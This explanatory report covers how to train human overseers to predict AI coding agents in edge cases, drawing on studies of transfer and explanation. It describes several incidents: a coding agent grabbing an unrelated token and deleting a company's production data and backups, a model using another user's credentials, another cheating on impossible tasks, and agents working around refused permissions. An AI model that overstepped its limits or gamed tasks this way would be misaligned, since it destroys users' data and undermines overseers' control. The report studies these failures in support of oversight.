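# Training human overseers to predict how an AI agent will act in new edge cases

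## What an overseer has to predict

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps, such as running commands or moving a robot, rather than only answering questions. Organisations that use agents often assign people, called overseers, to watch them and step in when needed. Overseers usually start with procedural onboarding, introductory training that teaches the steps, rules and checklists for supervising a system. This prepares them for typical cases, but problems tend to arise in edge cases, situations near a boundary where the agent's behaviour changes, for example from asking permission to acting alone. Educational psychologists, AI researchers and people who train pilots all have some evidence about what kind of instruction helps a person predict an agent's action in such cases.

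### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one containing customers' records. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an online service with its owner's authority, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used the token to tell the service of Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume, which erased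 both the production data and the backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer at the time. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane.

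What would an overseer sitting next to Crane, ready to press the stop key, have needed to know to predict this?

Overseers would have needed to know how this agent behaves when something blocks it, and some of that information was public. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes a case from internal use in which someone asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model had no login. Instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found an access token it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another case, the model believed that a process it had started was broken, and it shut down all of the user's running processes. An overseer who had read about those two cases would have had good grounds to expect the token search at PocketOS.

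The deletion was harder to predict, because the same document also gave grounds for confidence. Anthropic had run the model through more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. But when the model worked through a graphical interface, it got around obstacles without permission more often than earlier models did, even under instructions that discouraged this. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, it cheated in 50% of runs, and in 23% when the prompt told it to report the problem instead. A careful reader could have expected the agent to borrow a key but not to destroy anything.

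Crane had given the agent written rules, an organisation's instructions for how an agent should behave. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent's reply, which Crane calls a confession, quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git is a tool that tracks versions of code). The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question, but it suggests that the rule was among the agent's instructions. An overseer who mistook the rule for the agent policy, the mapping from situations to actions that an agent actually follows, would have predicted wrongly. The rule also fit the case poorly, since deleting a database volume is not a git command and is far worse than most of them.

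Even an overseer who correctly predicted the agent's next command would have needed to know what the token allowed and whether the deletion could be undone to judge how much damage it would do. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, of Railway, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the widest access the company offers. Abdelwahab adds that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick, whereas Crane maintains that every token was effectively all-powerful. Both accounts agree that the command took effect immediately. But Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, so someone who had learned the service there would have expected to be able to reverse it.

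Psychologists use the term mental model for the beliefs about how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. Crane summed up his mental model when he told Leib, "I thought we were protected." An adequate model would have included how the agent tended to act, which keys it could reach and what each key gave access to.

### Predicting, detecting and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a person who attentively watches the screen while an agent deletes the database has not exercised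 effective oversight.

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop. The overseer monitors, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides whether to intervene, acts on that decision, and then watches the effect. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, which Crane's situation called for, from the slower work of designers who follow a system over weeks and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and read them correctly. Gaube and colleagues also note that the delay between a cue and the failure limits what anyone can do about it. Evidence that builds up during a nine-second deletion is therefore of little use.

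Prediction is worth treating as a separate task because a person can be good at it and poor at detecting errors or deciding whether to intervene, or the reverse. An overseer who predicts well can say, at the credential mismatch, that the agent is about to look for another key. Detecting an error means recognising, after the agent has acted, that something has gone wrong. Deciding whether to intervene depends on both prediction and detection, and on what is at stake.

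Detection, for instance, depends heavily on whether the error is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes passed the available checks despite a silent defect, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and felt confident while doing so. The PocketOS deletion was highly visible. Crane's phone filled with messages because systems were going down, and he detected the deletion almost immediately, but too late to prevent it.

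*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 incidents with coding agents from public bug reports. No one described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan included only incidents with real consequences, so the sample would seldom include someone who foresaw a deletion and prevented it, which makes the zero less striking. It may be more telling that in 17 of the 30 incidents, a control existed but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Crane was in much the same position with his token.

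An overseer who correctly predicts what an agent will do still has to decide whether to step in. If the volume had held only test data, letting the agent delete it might have been sensible, and an agent that is halted at every risky-looking step will get little done. Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that an intervention must be available without unacceptable drawbacks. People who face a stream of approval requests may also approve them without paying close attention, as some of the regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they did. Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, so Yan treats noticing, intervening and recovering as separate steps.

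### The prediction task

Researchers measure foresight with a prediction task, in which a person sees a new situation and says what the AI will do before seeing what it does. In a version for PocketOS, the overseer would watch a replay of the session up to the credential mismatch, then predict the agent's next move. The agent might ask the user for the right credentials, give up, look for another key, or delete something. The overseer's score would depend only on whether the prediction matched what the agent did next.

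An overseer has to predict what the agent will do, even if it should do something else, and participants need to be told this. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people saw a question, a language model's answer, and a follow-up question. They guessed whether the model would answer yes or no to the follow-up, first without and then with an explanation of the model's reasoning. The instructions stressed that they should guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong or unreasonable. An overseer would make the corresponding mistake by predicting that an agent will ask somebody about a credential mismatch because a sensible engineer would.

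Some prediction tasks demand more than others. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) tested people on two tasks involving Vicki, a system that answers questions about images. In failure prediction, people said whether Vicki would get a question right. In knowledge prediction, they had to pick the exact answer Vicki would give. At PocketOS, an overseer with a vague sense that the agent was unreliable around logins could have predicted a failure without foreseeing the deletion. When an agent acts over time, an overseer may have to predict a whole sequence of actions. Participants in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) watched three runs of an agent moving around a simple grid world, then the first 19 steps of another run, and predicted the next five steps.

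People can also be right for bad reasons. Someone who believes all AI is reckless would have predicted the PocketOS case correctly but been wrong about many uneventful sessions before it. *Micro-entries* (2020) notes that a simple prediction task may not reveal whether someone understands why the result will happen, and recommends also asking for confidence ratings and written explanations.

A single percentage of correct predictions is a poor score for an overseer. A correct prediction of misbehaviour or failure is a hit, and a prediction of either that doesn't come true is a false alarm. In an invented but plausible set of 1,000 sessions, the agent misuses a credential in 10. An overseer who always predicts good behaviour is right 99% of the time but scores no hits. Another overseer flags 50 sessions, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. With 8 hits, 42 false alarms and 2 misses, the second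 overseer is right in only 95.6% of sessions, but almost anyone would prefer to have that overseer on duty.

Much research on people working with AI measures how accurate the human and the AI are together, rather than how well the human predicts the AI. The usual goal is complementarity, a joint performance better than either could manage alone. Poor prediction can hurt joint performance. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier work in which AI systems that performed well by themselves made the team worse because people could not predict them. But joint accuracy cannot replace a prediction task. If a person accepts everything from an agent that is right 97% of the time, the team is also right 97% of the time, even though the person has predicted nothing. Another person may foresee every failure but lack the authority to prevent any, so the joint score will not reflect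 their skill.

### Untrained cases

An untrained case is one of a kind that the overseer's training did not include, whether or not the agent's did. At PocketOS, the agent's training may well have included such cases. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that over-eager behaviour was among the most common problems, so obstacles of this general sort were probably familiar to the agent, if not to the people using it. In a situation like that, knowledge of such cases already exists and a trainer can pass it on, perhaps as a failure pattern, which is a description of a group of inputs on which an AI system often errs.

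A case can also lie outside the agent's training, so there may be no earlier behaviour to study. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses this problem formally for an observer who has only the agent's behaviour and its consequences as evidence. Two different models of the world can both fit everything the agent has done in one domain but lead to different decisions once conditions change, and the observer cannot tell which one the agent uses. Similarly, an agent that has completed a hundred smooth sessions with working credentials might ask when it is blocked, or it might improvise. To find out which, an overseer has to see the agent blocked, ideally next to a session that is otherwise the same. Examples chosen to differ in one important feature, so that comparing them shows its effect, are called contrasting cases.

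The paper calls an agent weakly predictable under a shift σ, in a situation C = c, if at least one decision is provably sub-optimal, so the observer can rule it out. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability would be enough for many oversight purposes. For example, a guarantee that the agent will not delete a volume is useful even if the overseer can't predict its next step. But the guarantee depends on the agent choosing whatever is best according to its own model of the world, which is a strong assumption for a present-day language model.

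Without such guarantees, an overseer facing a case they weren't trained on has to rely on transfer, which means applying something learned in one situation to another. Transfer is near if the two situations are alike. For example, someone who has seen an agent use a stray GitHub token expects it to use a stray Railway token. Transfer is far if the situations differ in content or context, as when the same person expects a travel-booking agent to charge a colleague's stored card after the company card fails.

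Psychologists make a related distinction between routine expertise, which is fast, accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem, and adaptive expertise, which is the ability to work out a response when familiar procedures do not fit. Checking the month's fiftieth ordinary database update takes routine expertise. But asking which other keys the agent could reach at PocketOS would have taken adaptive expertise, because a checklist for staging work would probably not have prompted the question.

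## How people predict AI behaviour without training

Untrained overseers still form expectations about how an agent will behave. They draw on what they know about people, or they assume the agent will repeat what it did last time. It helps to know these habits because training has to correct them where they mislead.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model of the time answer one question correctly changed people's predictions about whether it would answer another correctly. They call the rule people use to make these predictions the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

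Online respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the model, so its reputation couldn't influence the estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and included reasoning puzzles and subjects such as law and mathematics. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and favoured those pairs over seven rounds of the survey. They collected 18,972 examples.

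People generalised in a fairly regular way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would change a belief, while a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones, with BERT putting the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. BERT also predicted that getting an easy question about colour right would do little to raise people's expectations of a model on a hard chemistry question, but that getting it wrong would lower them.

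This is a reasonable way to judge people, since someone who fails at simple sums probably can't do calculus. It worked less well for language models. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also solved a problem about consumption and saving but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

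A more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But after a short trial, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, while the second seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all three kinds of question. If each kind comes up equally often, the first model answers all its questions correctly and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

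Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by scoring each pair of questions as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b). Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the probability the person gave to a correct answer, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, using the model makes sense only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at 99% (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

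That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. No one in the study chose tasks for a model. The beliefs came from BERT, and the score is an average over 500 randomly sampled pairs, including many that a cautious person would never have given to a model. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the gap of 0.013 means people would have been only a percentage point or two more confident about GPT-4's wrong answers than about Alpaca's.

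All eight models are now out of date, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they learned more about language models. But the argument applies to any system whose abilities do not cluster the way a person's do. Although the survey asked only about answers, not actions, an overseer who has watched an agent carry out a difficult database migration may well assume that it can be trusted with a simple clean-up.

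### Watching an agent act

People can predict an agent's actions quite well when it follows a simple, fixed rule. In the grid-world study *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, researchers wrote ten scripts for agents, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. They also built ROTE, a program that writes short pieces of code to explain an agent's moves so far, then predicts its next moves by giving more weight to the code that fits best. People and ROTE did not differ significantly in accuracy when predicting the scripted agents, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

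In another part of the study, human players controlled the figure on the grid. People were better than ROTE at predicting players who had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L shape, although people were better at predicting a clockwise patrol. Despite this exception, the results suggest that looking for a purpose helps people predict behaviour that has one.

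Two of the scripts show how an observer can predict an agent correctly and still be unprepared for a new situation. One agent patrols the walls clockwise. Another also makes a clockwise circuit of the corners, but its script penalises touching coloured blocks, so it leaves the wall to go around them. If no blocks lay along the walls, the two agents would walk the same loop, and an observer who had predicted every step of the second agent's patrol would have no reason to expect it to turn away when a block appeared.

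Agents that are still learning are harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to higher numerical rewards. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots early, midway and late in their training. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. The observers described the robots' goals, knowledge and decision-making, often in human terms. In an earlier round of nine interviews, one observer inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety.

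The 34 observers' ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time and followed the robots' real progress. The observers also noticed which robot was learning faster at each stage. But they made mistakes about what particular behaviour meant. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) identifies these mistakes from the 816 written answers.

Observers often mistook exploration for randomness or for a failure to learn. "The robot is not learning here at all," wrote one. They were partly right about randomness, because agents of this kind often explore by choosing some of their moves at random. In a version of the cleaning task that Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens built for their own simulation, the agent did so about one time in ten. But a random move does not mean that the agent as a whole has no direction, because it discovers what earns a reward by trying things out.

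Observers also overlooked gradual improvement. The cleaning robot keeps an estimate of how good each move is from each square. When it first reaches the exit, it mainly updates its estimate for the final move. Later runs improve the estimate for the move before that, and so on back towards the start. The robot can therefore be learning on every run while its opening moves still look aimless. When the robot made an error on its third attempt, one observer thought it had gained some knowledge and then lost it. Others thought it had the wrong priorities, for instance that avoiding furniture had become a main goal and was getting it stuck.

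The observers judged what was going on inside the robot by its visible success. Most overseers will not be watching an agent in the middle of this kind of training, so they may never make these exact mistakes, but they can misjudge a coding agent in the same way. Three failed commands in a row may make the agent look lost when it is narrowing down the cause of a fault. An agent may also run smoothly while taking a route nobody would have approved.

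### What working developers assume

Developers who use coding agents every day have had much more practice than the people in these experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they said they were doing. At least 41 of the 115 must have given both answers.

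In interviews, practitioners felt confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and less sure about how an agent decided what to do or when to ask for permission. Much of their understanding came after the agent had acted. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning trace or logs. Reviewing work this way gives people good practice at detecting errors, but it doesn't require them to predict what the agent will do, and the study didn't test whether they could. The figures are also self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues point out that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

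Expectations still matter a great deal to how these practitioners work, partly because they look more closely when something surprises them. Among the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 63.6% said they checked a request more carefully if it was unexpected. This rule is sensible for someone with accurate expectations, but it gives no protection when a request looks normal and the agent then does something else, which one interviewee said had happened after they approved an action. Familiarity also weakens the rule. About a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee explained that the agent kept asking for similar permissions until "I stopped caring".

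Some of the surprises came from expecting an agent to interpret permissions as a colleague would. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. After a while it stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. A colleague would probably understand that refusing a command also rules out reaching the same goal another way, and that having access to a workspace doesn't mean having permission to change everything in it. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. Expecting an agent to act like a colleague would also have misled an overseer at PocketOS, where the agent treated a credential mismatch as an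 obstacle to get around.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe the shortcuts that experienced developers use when they review an agent's finished work. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Each shortcut rests on an assumption about how agents behave:

- The agent did what its plan said it would do, so checking the plan can replace much of the checking of the work.
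- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the agent's output or summary will reveal any serious problem.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The last of these is the most worrying for oversight, because people trust the agent more when they are less able to check its work. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt, but this is reassuring only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. Relying on tests also has a known weakness. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed defects in code that passed the available checks.

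Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard the shortcuts as laziness, because agents produce more code than a person can read closely and reviewers have to save effort somewhere. Many of the developers also took precautions before an agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. But developers based these precautions on failures they had already met or could imagine, so there was probably no precaution against a failure nobody had thought of.

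Few of these developers watched their agents in real time, perhaps because they mostly gave them small, quick tasks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues a year later, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. The two groups are too different to show that practice has changed, but they show that experience alone leaves some developers supervising mainly by checking results, which gives them little feedback on their predictions.

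### Explanations as an alternative to training

If people's own assumptions are unreliable, having the AI explain itself might be easier than training the overseer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The researchers took 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, from a collection that includes questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and altered each one in seven ways. Volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered versions before and after reading its explanation of the original answer.

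Language models wrote three of the seven versions without a fixed procedure. Each of the other four had a particular kind of change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or changing a premise of the question. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin might become a question about a president, with France no longer having a king.

| How the researchers altered the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
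|---|---|---|
| Changed a quantity word | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Free rewrite by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Free rewrite by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Free rewrite by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Changed an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
| All versions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, the volunteers made 14 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations than without them, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always predicted first without an explanation, so a second look at the same question could account for some of both increases. Even so, the combination is bad for oversight, because an overseer who feels much surer but is hardly more accurate has less reason to look closely at the next case.

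The scores at the bottom of the table are below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. To get only 36% right, people must have been following some rule that misled them. One likely rule is anchoring, which here means predicting that the model will give the same answer as before. Some volunteers wrote that they had done this. Anchoring works well when the new question is nearly a paraphrase of the old one, and fails when the change reverses the answer. The researchers did not measure how often people anchored, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, it matters particularly for edge cases, because an overseer who has seen an agent ask permission ten times will expect it to ask again.

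The researchers measured anchoring in language models that acted as judges in the same prediction task. Seeing GPT-4's explanations generally made the judges less likely to repeat its original answer as their prediction. The drop was largest, at roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, when that answer had been wrong and another language model had freely rewritten the question. It almost vanished when the answer had been wrong but the rewrite had changed an assumption instead. The judges' accuracy also rose much more than people's did, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These results are a poor guide to how human overseers would respond, because on the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

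The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the model would apply again. For instance, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out its answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations seemed to help less when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. They could also mislead volunteers by sounding relevant. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

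Better explanations might fix this, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tried to train models to produce them. The paper treats an explanation as a claim that can be tested by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 out of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 response out of 30. Anyone who knew that the names were misleading Gemma could have predicted that changing them would reduce the errors.

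Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations of this kind. They then gave the models' new explanations to other language models, called simulators, which predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. The simulators were models, so the same pattern may not hold for human overseers of different skill levels. Still, an explanation can make a good predictor worse, which is a reason to test explanations on skilled overseers before relying on them.

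Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none of them made its predictions better than they were from the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it rarely connected them, and an overseer needs that connection to predict an edge case. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the feature did cause the behaviour.

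In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, a model that had studied enough examples of another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. The experiment gave two small models the same training in predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The result is evidence against giving special trust to a model's account of itself, as people may do because the model is the one doing the thinking. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour.

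## How far training carries to new situations

If an agent's own explanations help overseers so little, overseers have to rely more on training. No course can include every situation they will meet, so its value depends on how much of what they learn carries over to new ones. Psychologists call this transfer. They have studied it since the start of the twentieth century, mostly with puzzles and school subjects, and still disagree about how common it is. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites Detterman (1993) for the view that evidence of transfer is very hard to find, and other researchers for the view that it is everywhere if one knows where to look. They disagree partly because the experiments differ so much in what people learned, how unlike the new situation was, and whether anyone told them that the lesson applied.

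### Identical elements

One old argument for teaching Latin was that it strengthens the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the narrower claim that practising one task improves performance on closely related ones. They measured how well people did several tasks, trained them on a similar task until they improved, and then retested them on the original tasks. In one exercise, people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s. In another, they estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess.

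After one to two thousand guesses, people were much better at judging the rectangles. They generally improved less on other shapes of similar size, and some did not improve on the tests. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads from one task to another only where the two share identical elements. An element can be a piece of knowledge, such as what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like, which a person can then compare with a triangle. It can also be a habit. Only one participant, listed as Be., improved no more on shapes like the practised ones than on different ones. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to a habit of correcting for a constant error, such as always guessing too low. That correction helps as much with a triangle as with a rectangle.

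The theory fits results a little too easily, because a researcher can usually find a shared element after transfer has occurred and a missing one when it has not. But trainers can still use it to assess any planned lesson, by asking what the lesson and the new case have in common that an overseer could use. The GitHub incident in Anthropic's report and the PocketOS deletion both involved a missing credential and another key within reach. It is less certain that someone who knew about the first would have thought of it during the second.

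### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The doctor can solve this by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so the general sends small groups along many roads to arrive at the same moment.

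Only 8% of the students who read no story found the solution. Of those who read the story about the general, could look back at it, and were told it might contain hints, 76% found all or part of the solution.

A later experiment by Gick and Holyoak showed how much the note mattered. They presented the story as a memory exercise, between two irrelevant stories, and then gave students the tumour problem. When the instructions included a note that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without the note, only 3 of 15 did, and 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. So the students without the note had the knowledge they needed, but most did not retrieve it.

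Those groups were tiny, but later work found the same pattern. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical solution rates of about 10% with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both a story and a hint.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, gave students two stories with the same solution. In the second, a fire chief has many people throw water on a blaze from all sides. Students who described how the two stories were alike solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read only one of them. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people form a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated the experiment with 77 students and added groups who read two stories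 but did not compare them.

| What the students read and did | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Two analogous stories, compared in writing | 47% | 68% |
| Two analogous stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One analogous and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One analogous and one unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Each group had only 19 or 20 students, so small differences aren't meaningful. In the top two rows, students who had not compared the stories did about as well after the hint as those who had. Comparing the stories seems to have helped students think of the solution rather than apply it.

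Even this advantage largely disappeared in Catrambone and Holyoak's next experiment, in which students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the tumour problem. Only 11% of those who had compared two stories then solved it without a hint, which is about the rate for people who have read nothing. With the hint, the figure rose to 71%. After a week, the rates were 7% without the hint and 47% with it. Catrambone and Holyoak suspect that the change of context caused most of the drop, since the extra week made little further difference to how many students solved the problem unaided.

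In a later experiment, 74% of 23 students solved the tumour problem unaided a week after training. They had studied three example stories and answered detailed questions that drew attention to the features the stories shared. The problem's text also included a clue, a mention of rays reaching the tumour "all at once". In the previous experiment, which tested students with similar training after half an hour at most, 53% solved the version with the clue and 18% solved the version without it. Overseers are unlikely to get such a clue in a real incident.

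Holyoak and Koh studied what makes a lesson come to mind. They distinguished surface features, which don't affect whether a solution works, from structural features, which do. Their students read about a broken lightbulb that a laser could repair, although a full-strength beam would shatter the glass. Some read a version with ultrasound instead of a laser, which is a surface change. In other versions, the glass was not at risk, but each machine was too weak to do the job alone. That is a structural change, because several machines are still needed but they no longer have to be aimed from different directions.

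When both features matched the tumour problem, 69% of students solved it without a hint. The rate fell to 38% if only the instrument differed, 33% if only the reason for using several beams differed, and 13% if both did. After a hint, changing the instrument made no significant difference, but changing the reason, a structural feature, still did. Surface features such as the instrument therefore affected whether students thought of the lightbulb, but had little influence on whether they could use it once reminded.

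An overseer who remembers the GitHub token will probably think of it when an agent finds a Railway token, but perhaps not when a travel-booking agent tries to use a colleague's card. The overseer may also apply the lesson where it doesn't fit, such as when the agent uses a token that somebody issued for exactly this task.

In Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments, a lesson misled some students. Students first had to suggest their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 went on to propose spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading the treatment out fails because the rays still harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. A helpful story also seemed to reduce the number of other ideas students had. Those who had read how the general succeeded offered an average of 1.17 other solutions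 to the tumour problem, compared with 2.12 from students with no story. An overseer who has just learned about one dramatic failure may similarly stop considering that the agent could ask.

### Distance has several dimensions

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long dispute about far transfer on researchers comparing experiments that have little in common. They classify experiments on nine dimensions. Three concern the content:

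- the learned skill, which can be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle
- the change in performance that the researcher looks for, such as greater speed or accuracy
- the demands on memory, which are low if someone tells the learner which lesson to use and high if the learner has to recall it and recognise that it applies

The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity, the social setting, and the modality, such as reading or working with one's hands.

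A new situation can be close to the training in one way and far from it in another. Holyoak and Koh gave students the lightbulb problem three to seven days after their psychology class had discussed the tumour problem, and 81% solved it without a hint, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not mention the tumour problem. Catrambone and Holyoak's students waited only half an hour between the story about the general and the tumour problem, and 11% solved the tumour problem. Barnett and Ceci therefore reject a single figure for the size of far transfer. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but note that nobody has tested the conditions that matter for many important questions.

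Their scheme can also help plan tests for overseers. Suppose a developer takes a one-day course on what a particular coding agent does when something blocks it. Four later tests would be distant from the course in different ways.

| Test | Example | What changes for the overseer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, new task | The agent lacks a password while publishing a website, not while updating a database | The details of the task | Near on almost every dimension |
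| Same agent, new tool | The agent clicks through a web dashboard instead of typing commands | Modality, and knowledge of what the tool can do | Near in field, further in modality |
| Same agent, new domain | The agent books staff travel and a payment fails | Field of knowledge, purpose and social setting | Far in content and context |
| New agent, months later | Another company's coding agent has replaced the first one | Time, memory demands and the agent itself | Far in time, possibly near in field |

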